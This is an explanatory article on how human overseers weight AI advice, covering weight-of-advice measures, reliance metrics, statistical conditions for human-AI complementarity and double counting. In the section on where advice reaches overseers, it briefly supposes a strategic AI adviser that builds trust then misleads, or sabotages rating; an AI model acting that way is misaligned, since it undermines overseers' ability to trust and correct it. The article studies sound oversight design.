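# How human overseers weight AI advice, and when discounting it helps

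## How advice is measured, and where AI advice enters oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system produces or proposes and makes the final decision. Increasingly, a second AI helps with the checking by supplying a verdict, a rating or a recommended action, and the person decides how far to follow it. Psychologists have long studied how much weight people give advice and how much they should give it, but the question is partly new when the advice is used to supervise machines.

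*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant, built at Google DeepMind, that helps human raters judge whether a sentence in a chatbot's reply is true. The assistant, a second AI, splits the sentence into factual claims, searches for evidence, quotes passages, gives reasoning on each claim and rates the sentence as a whole. Raters can also search the web themselves. In the fullest version, they saw a confidence figure, which was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority when the researchers ran the model 50 times. For example, a rater inclined to call the sentence accurate might see that the AI rated it "inaccurate" with 65% confidence. The rater can then keep their initial judgment, switch, or go back to the evidence.

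Here, the overseer is the rater, who makes the final judgment, and the adviser is the second AI, whose judgment the overseer sees first. Discounting advice means giving it less weight. Whether an overseer discounts advice too much depends on how well they would have judged with a different weight, so the weight has to be measurable.

### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists developed a method for studying advice in the 1990s, with human advisers in mind. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" is responsible for the decision and an "advisor" only contributes to it. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, earlier research on group decisions mostly studied members of equal standing, while research on individual decisions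 left other people out. Neither covered cases like a patient consulting a doctor, in which two people contribute but one decides.

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* describes a three-step design as still the predominant one for experiments on advice taking. The judge first makes an estimate alone, such as the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the judge the adviser's estimate. The judge then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first, and the second estimate is the one that counts.

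As Treffenstädt points out, many of these experiments have no live adviser, and the advice is a computer-generated number or an estimate from a participant in an earlier study. An AI fits easily into this limited role. But the design also leaves out any response the adviser might make to the judge, which matters when advisers may have aims of their own.

### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

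weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a judge first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and gives a final estimate of 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or about 0.38, and the remaining 0.62 is on the judge's own estimate. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means both estimates counted equally, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice. Averages of 0.2 to 0.3 are common with human advisers. Psychologists call this pattern egocentric discounting, in which people give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants.

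Judging whether the judge gave the advice the right weight also requires the true value. If the true value in the example is 170, the judge should have moved further. If it is 140, any move towards the advice made the estimate worse. The ideal weight for a single case is (truth − first) / (advice − first), which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. The best weight therefore has to be one that does well over many cases, and *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* aims to find it.

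The formula can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. With the first estimate still at 150 and the final one at 155, advice of 151 gives a weight of 5. If the final estimate were 149 instead, the weight would be −1. If the advice were exactly 150, the formula would divide by zero. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when judges move away from both estimates. Some researchers clip such values to the nearest bound, which keeps one odd trial from dominating an average but may also hide something real, such as a judge who reconsidered and found a new reason to change the estimate.

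Averages can also mislead because different behavior can produce the same average. The mean weight is 0.3 if every judge moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or if 30% of judges adopt it whole and the rest ignore it. This matters for oversight because, when the adviser is badly wrong, judges who compromise all make a moderate error, while those who adopt the advice make the adviser's full error. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice taking in two stages. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then chooses a weight between 0 and 1 only if compromising.

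In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose replacing the ratio with regression. They argue that ratio formulas create measurement problems and tie research to one experimental design. Regression uses many trials together to estimate how strongly final judgments move with the advice, so no single trial with a tiny denominator can dominate the result.

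### Yes-or-no advice

A rater choosing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" can't move partway toward the AI's answer. If the rater initially agrees with the AI, the weight is undefined; if they disagree, it can only be 0 or 1. Many oversight decisions are also binary (approve or block, true or false), so researchers count cases instead.

The rest of the definitions use an invented example. A rater judges 100 sentences alone and then sees an AI's verdict on each. Both are right on 60 sentences, only the AI on 20, only the rater on 10, and neither on the remaining 10. The rater alone scores 70% and the AI 80%. They agree on 70 sentences and disagree on 30.

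*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, reports that two simple measures are widely used. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. In the example, a rater who never looked at the advice would still score at least 70%, so this fraction is a poor sign of influence. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. If the rater switches on 15 of the 30 disputed sentences, the switch fraction is 50%. Neither fraction measures whether the rater switched on the right sentences.

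Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the switching rate in two to capture this:

- Relative AI reliance is the rate of rightly accepting advice. Of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, it is the share in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance is the rate of rightly rejecting advice. Of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, it is the share in which the person stays right.

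If 12 of the rater's 15 switches were corrections and 3 were mistakes, relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. Adopting every verdict gives scores of 1 and 0, and ignoring every verdict gives 0 and 1, so a rater has to tell good advice from bad to score high on both.

Both rates require a first judgment, but many real interfaces never collect one because they show the AI's verdict from the start. In those cases, researchers can compare people who have the assistant with people who do not, as Jain and colleagues did. Asking for a first judgment is also a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves before they see the advice, so results from the three-step experiment may not carry over to a workplace that skips the first step.

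### Over-reliance, under-reliance and what a team achieves

Under-reliance is failing to follow correct advice, which the rater in the example does 8 times. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one would have done better without it, which the rater does 3 times.

Raees and Papangelis lay out all eight combinations of right and wrong across first judgment, advice and final decision, and show that an older convention omits the second half of that definition. It counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same error. That convention raises the rater's over-reliance count from 3 to 13 by adding the 10 sentences that both the rater and the AI got wrong. The larger number may be useful for measuring how many errors remain in the final decisions, but it overstates the damage done by the advice.

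The effect on accuracy has its own pair of terms. Augmentation means that the person with advice is more accurate than the person alone. Complementarity means that the two together are more accurate than the person alone and also more accurate than the AI alone. Here are five ways the same rater might treat the same 30 disagreements, assuming that the rater leaves the other 70 answers as they were:

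| What the rater does | Own errors corrected (of 20) | Right answers kept (of 10) | Final accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every verdict | 0 | 10 | 70% | No change |
| Switches mostly on the wrong sentences | 4 | 3 | 67% | Worse than alone |
| Switches on half the disagreements | 12 | 7 | 79% | Augmentation |
| Adopts every verdict | 20 | 0 | 80% | Augmentation |
| Switches more selectively | 16 | 7 | 83% | Complementarity |

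The rater who adopts all of the AI's advice contributes nothing, but still outperforms the one who switches to the AI's answer in half the cases where they disagree with it. So a study that reports only an improvement over unassisted people has not shown that the people added anything.

### Three benchmarks

The table uses two standards, the person's score alone (70%) and the better of the person's and the AI's separate scores (80%). In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add a third, the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and chooses, case by case, between the person's answer and the AI's. They call this third standard the rational benchmark and the better of the two separate scores the rational baseline.

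Suppose, for example, that the only further information is the AI's confidence. The AI's confidence is low on 12 of the 30 disagreements, and the rater is right on 8 of those. The AI is right on 16 of the other 18. The rater does best on average by keeping their own answer on the 12 and following the AI on the 18, which gives 60 + 8 + 16 = 84 right answers.

The rater who scored 79% fell 5 points short of the best policy's score. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two parts, using the reliance level, which is the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person. The rater followed the AI in 15 of 30 disagreements, while the best policy follows it in 18. Someone limited to 15 switches would do best to make them all in the high-confidence group, and could expect to score about 81.7%. About 2.3 of the lost points therefore come from following the AI too seldom (reliance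 loss), and about 2.7 from following it on the wrong sentences (discrimination loss). The two losses may well need different remedies. Information about the AI's overall accuracy could change how often a rater follows it, but picking the right cases requires clearer evidence or more effort on each one.

The rational benchmark also avoids judging decisions by hindsight. If an AI is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case, following it is sensible even in the case it gets wrong, although a count of accepted errors would classify that decision as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues observe that when the AI's errors have no recognisable pattern, the only sensible policy is to follow it always if it is more accurate than the overseer and never if it is less accurate. Even a very careful overseer then cannot achieve complementarity by choosing case by case.

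Some studies report a still higher figure, the score of an "oracle router" that picks the right answer whenever either party has it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases where the person is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity", and the reverse share the "risk". In the example these are 10% and 20%, so the oracle router would score the AI's 80% plus the opportunity, or 90%. This ceiling assumes perfect hindsight and is 6 points above what the confidence figures allow, so a team can fall short of it without having misused its advice.

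The relevant benchmark depends on whether a person must make the decision. If so, augmentation is enough to make the advice worth having. If an organisation could let the AI decide alone, involving a person improves accuracy only when there is complementarity, though there are other reasons to involve one, such as accountability or doubts about the AI's motives. The rational benchmark mainly shows how much of a shortfall better use of the advice could recover.

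### Where AI advice reaches overseers

The rater in the opening case may be producing training data. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of their outputs, so if the rater adopts an AI adviser's error, the next model can learn it. Developers also use such ratings to evaluate how often a finished model states falsehoods or behaves badly. A single wrong rating does less damage in evaluation, but if raters systematically defer to one adviser, the evaluation will miss whatever that adviser misses.

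Other overseers judge the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent may propose a plan that a person has to approve or block, or a monitor may flag something the agent has already done. Shi and colleagues' tasks include judging whether an agent's plan is safe and whether a model is being deceptive. The advice can take looser forms than a verdict. One of their assistants offers three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Another breaks the question into parts and fills in the ones the model is confident about, which the person can then edit. An overseer can follow such help closely even when it includes no single piece of advice from which to compute a weight.

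Professionals receive AI advice about their own cases rather than about an AI's conduct. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025), dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's advice and then decided again. Physicians keep the final decision for legal and ethical reasons. Their situation is close enough to that of other overseers to be informative, with the advantage that they have real expertise.

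In some systems, a routing rule decides in advance whether a person or the AI rates each case, so the overseer never weighs the AI's advice. For example, the rule may accept the AI's rating whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold and send the remaining cases to people. Jain and colleagues combined routing with advice by giving AI assistance to the people who rated the low-confidence cases. A routing rule gives the AI's rating a weight of either 1 or 0, and that weight can be too high or too low, just as a rater's can.

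In all these settings, the overseer or whoever designs the procedure must decide which weight gives the best final judgments. That depends on how accurate each party is, how often they make the same mistakes and what the overseer can tell about the case at hand. The best weight may also change if the adviser is strategic, choosing what to say for its effect on the decision, with aims that may differ from the overseer's. Schemmer and colleagues give the human example of a financial adviser who steers clients towards the products that pay the best bonus, and Jain and colleagues raise the possibility that future AIs will sabotage the rating process. A weight based on past accuracy assumes that the next piece of advice is produced in the same way as the earlier ones, but a strategic adviser could be right nine times so that the overseer follows its bad advice on the tenth.

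## Statistical theory: which weights let a person and an AI beat both

We assume for now that the AI is honest, meaning that it reports its best estimate regardless of the effect on the decision. The best weight for its advice then depends on how large the person's errors are, how large the AI's errors are, and how strongly their errors are correlated. The numerical examples in this section are invented unless credited to a study.

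### The best weight for two estimates

In a simple example, a person (J, for judge) and an AI (A) each estimate how many of a chatbot's last thousand replies broke a rule. Both are unbiased, meaning neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their typical errors, measured as standard deviations, are σ_J and σ_A. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 1 if the errors are always in the same direction and exactly proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be in opposite directions.

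If the final estimate puts weight w on the AI, its error is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the AI's error. Squaring this and averaging over many cases gives the error variance:

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_J² + w²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Jσ_A

Plotted against w, this is a parabola, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero. Solving for that point gives the best weight:

w* = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

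Suppose the person's typical error is 10, the AI's is 6 and ρ = 0. Then w* = 100/136, or about 0.74, and the team's typical error is 5.1. The AI is much more accurate than the person, but it should not get full weight, because the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's and partly cancel them.

Any weight between 0.47 and 1 beats both members. A weight of 1 gives the AI's own error of 6, and so does a weight of 0.47, because the parabola is symmetric around 0.74. Below 0.47, the team does worse than the AI alone, though it may still do better than the person. A weight of 0.3, about what people commonly give human advisers, produces an error of 7.2, which is augmentation without complementarity.

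The error correlation changes the picture quickly. With the typical errors still at 10 and 6:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the AI | Team's typical error | Weights that beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.69 | 4.4 | 0.37 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 0.64 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.0 | None |

At ρ = 0.6, the overseer does best by adopting the AI's estimate, and the person's estimate adds nothing. In general, a compromise between the two estimates can beat both only if ρ is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which here is 6/10. Above that point, the formula gives the AI's estimate a weight greater than 1. At ρ = 0.8 the weight is 1.3, so the final estimate should move past the AI's, away from the person's. The person's estimate is useful again because it indicates which way the AI has erred, but few overseers could know ρ precisely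 enough to try this.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) derives a geometric version of the condition for a fixed list of cases. Weighting moves the AI's answers only along the line towards the person's answers, so it can remove only the part of the AI's error that lies along that line. A person who often disagrees with the AI, but in directions unrelated to its errors, is therefore little help.

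### Averaging, choosing and bracketing

Overseers rarely know the three numbers in the formula, but they can average the two estimates or choose the one they think is better. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) compared these strategies using their PAR model, named after its three parameters: the probability that the judge identifies the better estimator, the accuracy gap between the two estimators, and the redundancy of their information.

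In the running example with unrelated errors, averaging gives a typical error of 5.8, compared with 6 for always choosing the AI, the more accurate party. If errors are unrelated, averaging beats always choosing the more accurate party until the other party's error variance is three times as large, or its typical error about 1.7 times as large.

Choosing one estimate looks better when one source is much more accurate than the other. If the AI's typical error were 3 and the person's were 10, with no correlation between them, averaging would give an error of 5.2 and always choosing the AI would give 3. But the overseer would have to pick the AI about 80% of the time to match averaging, because every wrong pick brings in the person's full error. Correlated errors also favour choosing. With errors of 10 and 6 and a correlation of 0.6, averaging gives 7.2, and an overseer who picks the AI more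 than 75% of the time does better.

Averaging helps when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Suppose the truth is 170 and the person estimates 150. If the AI estimates 163, both are too low. Their errors are 20 and 7, and the average, 156.5, is off by 13.5, the mean of the two errors. If the AI estimates 180, the errors are 20 and 10, but the average, 165, is off by only 5. Averaging is thus never worse than picking one of the two estimates at random, and it is better whenever the estimates bracket the truth. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many people wrongly believed that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

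Bracketing does not guarantee complementarity. If the errors are 20 on one side and 1 on the other, the average is off by 9.5, while the better estimate is off by only 1. Bracketing also becomes rarer as errors become more correlated, which is why *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* stresses independent errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two unbiased estimates bracket the truth half the time when ρ = 0, but only about 30% of the time when ρ = 0.6. A shared bias has a similar effect. If a person and an AI both tend to guess 5 too high, every weighted average of their estimates will also tend to be 5 too high.

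### How wrong the weight can be

Weighting by accuracy is better than averaging in theory, but it requires an overseer to estimate how much more accurate one party is than the other, and people may do this badly. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) models the effect of such misjudgments, assuming that the judge's and adviser's errors are unbiased and unrelated. Let m be the adviser's error variance divided by the judge's. The judge estimates this ratio as pm, where p above 1 means that the judge overrates their own accuracy relative to the adviser's, and so gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + pm).

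In the running example, m = 0.36. Suppose the overseer has p = 3, so they think the AI's error variance relative to their own is three times what it is. They believe they are slightly better than the AI and give it a weight of 0.48. The team's typical error is still 5.9, just below the AI's 6. Averaging the two estimates would have given 5.8. An overseer with the same misconception who chose between the estimates would have picked their own, with a typical error of 10.

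Bednarik and Schultze find that this pattern is general. Choosing the wrong estimate leads to a large error, which a wrong weight reduces by still including some of the better estimate. Weighting beats averaging when the judge and adviser differ at least moderately in ability and the judge has a rough idea of the difference. For example, if the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the adviser's, weighting is still better when the judge misjudges the ability ratio by 50% in either direction. Averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect.

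Choosing one answer beats averaging the two mainly when one source is far more accurate and the overseer knows which one it is but badly underestimates the difference. If the AI's typical error were 1 and the overseer's were 10, an overseer who believed the AI's error variance was about a third of their own would give the AI's answer a weight of 0.77. The weighted answer would have a typical error of 2.4, compared with 1 for the AI's answer alone.

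Studies of large groups usually favour plain averaging, because estimating a separate weight for every member adds too much error. Weighting is more practical with one overseer and one adviser, because there is only one ratio to estimate. When the AI is the better estimator and the two sets of errors are unrelated, giving the AI more than the ideal weight, up to 1, never makes the team worse than the AI alone, but giving it too little can.

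### Following the more confident member

With yes-or-no judgments, the pair's combined accuracy depends only on whom to follow when the two disagree. In the earlier example of 100 sentences, the rater and the AI were both right on 60 and disagreed on 30, and the AI was right on 20 of those 30.

If the rater settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, the expected score is 60 + 15 = 75, halfway between the rater's own 70 and the AI's 80. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, point out that the expected score is midway however correlated the errors are, so a team needs some information about individual cases to beat its better member. Confidence is the usual candidate, but in this example following the more confident member beats the AI only if that member is right in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements. The direction of a disagreement could also help,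 for instance if the AI's "inaccurate" verdicts are more reliable than its "accurate" ones.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also propose a threshold of error correlation above which no use of confidence can achieve complementarity. The formula is approximate and applies best when both members are barely better than chance. They also say that near-perfect members need almost unrelated errors, but under their formula the permitted correlation rises with accuracy. The threshold is therefore not a reliable guide, although correlation does reduce the possible gain. For example, if the rater's 70 right answers were all among the AI's 80, they would disagree in only 10 cases, and the AI would be right in all of them.

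*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for gains from combining people with language models: higher confidence must go with higher accuracy, and people and models must make different errors. The first condition is close to confidence sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is different, and measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. An AI that reports 80% confidence on every case and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no confidence sensitivity, so its confidence can't help a person decide when to defer to it in a disagreement.

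Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive a fuller condition. They use a stricter benchmark than most studies: a mixed pair of one human (H) and one machine (M) has to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. In their model, each member has a signal for the correct answer, with strength a and noise σ. If both kinds of member have the same noise, the accuracy of a pair rises with these quantities:

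- Mixed pair: r_HM = √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ_HM a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²)] / σ
- Two humans: r_HH = (a_H/σ) × √[2 / (1 + ρ_HH)]
- Two machines: r_MM = (a_M/σ) × √[2 / (1 + ρ_MM)]

The mixed pair is best when r_HM exceeds both of the others. If humans and machines have equally strong signals, this happens exactly when the human-machine correlation is lower than both the human-human and machine-machine correlations. If one signal is stronger, the mixed pair is best only when the gap in strength is within a limit. With a correlation of 0.4 between human and machine and 0.7 within each kind, the weaker signal must be nearly 80% as strong as the stronger one.

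Those correlations are realistic for the task that Steyvers and colleagues tested. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 noisy images into 16 categories. The inferred correlation was about 0.4 for a human and a machine, about 0.7 for two humans and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. Mixed pairs were often more accurate than pairs of two humans or two machines, even when one member was less accurate than the other. But AlexNet, an early network, was so much less accurate than the humans that adding it to a person did not always help as much as adding a second person.

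Confidence contributed a good deal to these results. On the noisiest images, the mixed pairs averaged 74.8% accuracy with all the information included, 73.8% without the human's confidence, and 70.1% without the machine's. The machine's confidence may have mattered more partly because the networks gave a probability for every category, while people chose only among low, medium and high. A statistical model fitted to images with known answers combined the judgments, so these are the gains possible with this information, and a person weighing the same advice might benefit much less.

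### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that good calibration alone does not make it safe to follow the more confident member of a human-AI pair. They suppose that the person and the AI each give perfectly calibrated probabilities, and that a fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no. The rule could be to follow the more confident member, or to average the probabilities and round.

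Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate member on every possible task. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, but they prove that every reliable rule essentially always defers to the same member, with one exception described below.

The proof takes a rule that sometimes overrides each member and builds a task on which it fails. Here is a small version for the rule of following the more confident member. The question is whether each of 12 sentences contains a factual error:

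| Number of sentences | Contains an error? | Person's probability of an error | AI's probability of an error | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 30% | No (wrong) |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% | No (right) |
| 7 | No | 0% | 30% | No (right) |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person gives five sentences a 60% chance of containing an error, and three of them do. The AI gives ten sentences a 30% chance, and three of them do. On the three sentences in the top row, the AI is 70% sure of "no" and the person is 60% sure of "yes", so the rule picks the AI's answer, which is wrong each time. The rule and the AI each get 9 of the 12 sentences right, while the person gets 10.

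If we add another 12 sentences with the roles of the person and the AI swapped, the person and the AI each get 19 of the 24 right. The rule gets 18, so the team does worse than either member. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 18.

The AI's 30% is correct on average over ten sentences but badly wrong on the three where the person suspects an error. Calibration describes how often a member is right at a given confidence overall, but not how often it is right when the other member disagrees. Peng and colleagues show that the same construction works against any rule that overrides the person for some pair of probabilities and the AI for another. They build one task around each override and join the tasks.

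The exception is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That member is then right whatever the other believes, so deferring to it is always safe. One member can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Peng and colleagues compare this to automated line calls in tennis. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, because the member may be right less than 95% of the time in cases where the two disagree.

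The theorem concerns the worst possible task, so it doesn't show that confidence usually misleads, and confidence clearly helped in the image experiment. Peng and colleagues identify two things that let other methods escape the result: independent judgments, and data on how the members' predictions relate to each other and to the true answers. In the 24-sentence example, even a short record of past disagreements would show that a suspicion held with 60% confidence should prevail over a denial held with 70%. The result also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging is always at least as good as the worse member, as it is for numerical estimates.

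### When an honest adviser deserves less weight

Correlated errors are often given as a reason to discount advice, but they can call for either more or less weight. The formula for the best weight can also take this form:

w* = 1/2 + (σ_J² − σ_A²) / [2(σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)]

As ρ rises, the second denominator shrinks and the best weighting shifts further towards the more accurate party. If the person's typical error is 6 and the AI's is 10, the best weight on the AI falls from 0.26 at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 0.6. An overseer who overlooked that correlation and kept the weight at 0.26 would have a typical error of 6.4, worse than the 6 they would have alone. If the two errors were swapped, the same correlation would be a reason to discount the person. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight remains one half, but the gain from combining them shrinks as ρ rises.

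Overseers can cause an AI's errors to correlate with their own. *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, a 2026 article listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, is about people who share their preliminary conclusions when they ask for advice, although advice improves accuracy most when advisers judge independently. Someone who tells a chatbot which answer they favour before asking its opinion may lose that independence in the same way.

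A clearer reason to discount the AI's advice is that its accuracy may be overstated. Suppose the overseer believes the AI's typical error is 6 when it is really 12. The person's is still 10, and ρ = 0. The weight of 0.74 then gives an error of 9.2, barely better than the person alone, while the correct weight of 0.41 gives 7.7. If the AI's real error were 15, a weight of 0.74 would give an error of 11.3, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

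Uncertainty about the AI's accuracy also lowers the best weight on its advice somewhat. If the AI's typical error is equally likely to be 6 or 12, the overseer should use the average of the two variances, which is 90. The best weight is then 0.53, below the 0.57 average of the best weights for the two cases, because large errors count disproportionately.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a more cautious overseer, who wants a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI, for any AI accuracy within a plausible range. The overseer knows their own accuracy and can see how the AI's answers relate to theirs, since AI answers are easy to collect. But they have too few true outcomes to check the AI's accuracy. For example, a scientist might be able to ask a model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments but run only a few.

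Byun and Wilder's rule starts from the person's estimate. It removes from the AI's answer whatever the person's estimate would already have predicted, and then moves the final estimate by a small fraction of what remains. If the AI is sure to carry some minimum of information, and its errors are unrelated or negatively related to the person's, the remainder must point towards the truth on average, so a small enough fraction always helps. With positively correlated errors, the guarantee requires that

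γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's judgments that is noise)

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's answer and the truth. An overseer whose judgments are 40% noise can therefore tolerate four times as much shared error as one whose judgments are 10% noise. A skilled overseer has less room to use advice of unknown quality safely. The guarantee is also only of augmentation, not of complementarity.

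Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predicting the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Of several prompts meant to make the model's errors differ more from people's, only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning, made either correlation negative. It lowered them to 0.50 and −0.34. Even with the negative correlation, combining the human and AI predictions reduced the squared error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone.

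Much of the 0.96 correlation may come from some gross error common to the human and model forecasts. In that dataset, the raw human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51 and the model's had 0.45. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.25. The figure of 0.22 is probably more typical of cases in which the human predictions are any good, and it leaves more room for gains.

### Double counting

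When a person and an AI draw on the same evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. One patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance rises to 83%. If the AI has only reread the doctor's test results and always flags the same patients, its flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the two flags for independent evidence would put the chance at 83% and might start treatment.

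Amin and colleagues model this mistake, known as correlation neglect, for numerical estimates. The person and the AI each average some of a common pool of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person weights the AI by its accuracy but treats its clues as all new, so the shared ones count twice. When λ is below one half, the advice still helps on balance, however weak the AI. When λ is above one half, the advice makes the person worse unless the AI's precision (one divided by its error variance) exceeds

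(τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

where τ_H is the precision of the person's evidence and τ_0 that of what everybody knew beforehand. With both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, AI advice does harm when the AI's precision is below 0.68. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the person with advice beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Above 1.10, the AI does better on its own. Once the overlap passes 0.75, there is no level of AI accuracy at which the team beats both.

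Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone must eventually do best as AI improves, but this assumes that people never learn to allow for the clues they share with the AI. In the same model, an ideal overseer who knows which clues are shared always benefits from the advice. An AI that reported only what the overseer had missed would help in much the same way.

Double counting can also happen after the overseer has finished. Suppose the overseer's report goes to an institution that also has the AI's own answer. The institution combines the two as if they were independent, weighting each by its precision. The typical errors are again 10 and 6, with ρ = 0:

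| Overseer's weight on the AI | Error variance of the overseer's report | AI's total weight in the end | Final error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 26.5 | 0.85 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 34.0 | 0.74 | 26.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.74 | 26.5 |

The overseer who used the best weight submits the best report, but the institution gets the worst result because the AI's answer is counted twice. The institution would have done better if the overseer had discounted the AI or ignored it altogether. This holds only if the institution adds the AI's answer later. If the overseer's report is final, ignoring the AI leaves an error variance of 100.

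Accuracy falls only slightly, with the typical error rising from 5.1 to 5.3, but the effect on confidence is larger. If the overseer uses a weight of 0.74, the institution will calculate a typical error of 3.9 when it is actually 5.3. If the overseer ignores the AI, the institution will correctly calculate 5.1. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue that people make a similar mistake. In their account, people place some confidence in agreement even when the opinions depend on one another, and undervalue independent opinions that conflict, so they can end up more confident in their less accurate judgments.

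The loss in accuracy grows when several overseers consult the same AI. Suppose ten people each have a typical error of 10, unrelated to the others' errors, and each gives the AI a weight of 0.74. Averaging their reports cancels most of their own errors but none of the AI's, so the average has a typical error of 4.5. If all ten had ignored the AI, their average would have had an error of 3.2. If the institution then combined that average with the AI's answer, giving the AI the best weight of only 0.22, the error would fall to 2.8.

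Those gains depend on the ten people erring independently. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.7, similar to what Steyvers and colleagues inferred for people sorting images, the average of ten people's judgments would have an error of 8.5 if they ignored the AI and 5.0 if they used it. An institution that recorded everyone's judgment before they saw the advice could still combine those judgments with the AI's answer and get an error of 4.9. It could also measure the correlations, which it cannot do from the final reports alone.

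## Laboratory experiments with human advisers

When a judge and an adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is one half. In experiments, people usually give advice less weight than that, even when the adviser is as accurate as they are. Psychologists established this with human advisers and have tested several explanations.

### How far people discount advice

In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to a low, medium or high level at estimating a quantity from related clues, known as a cue-learning task. In a subsequent test without feedback, participants could see an adviser's estimate and moved their own about 20–30% of the way towards it. Even well-trained judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Judges took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves. Experienced judges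 also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility when errors are costly. If they are right, the weight people give to advice depends on more than how accurate they think it is.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both.

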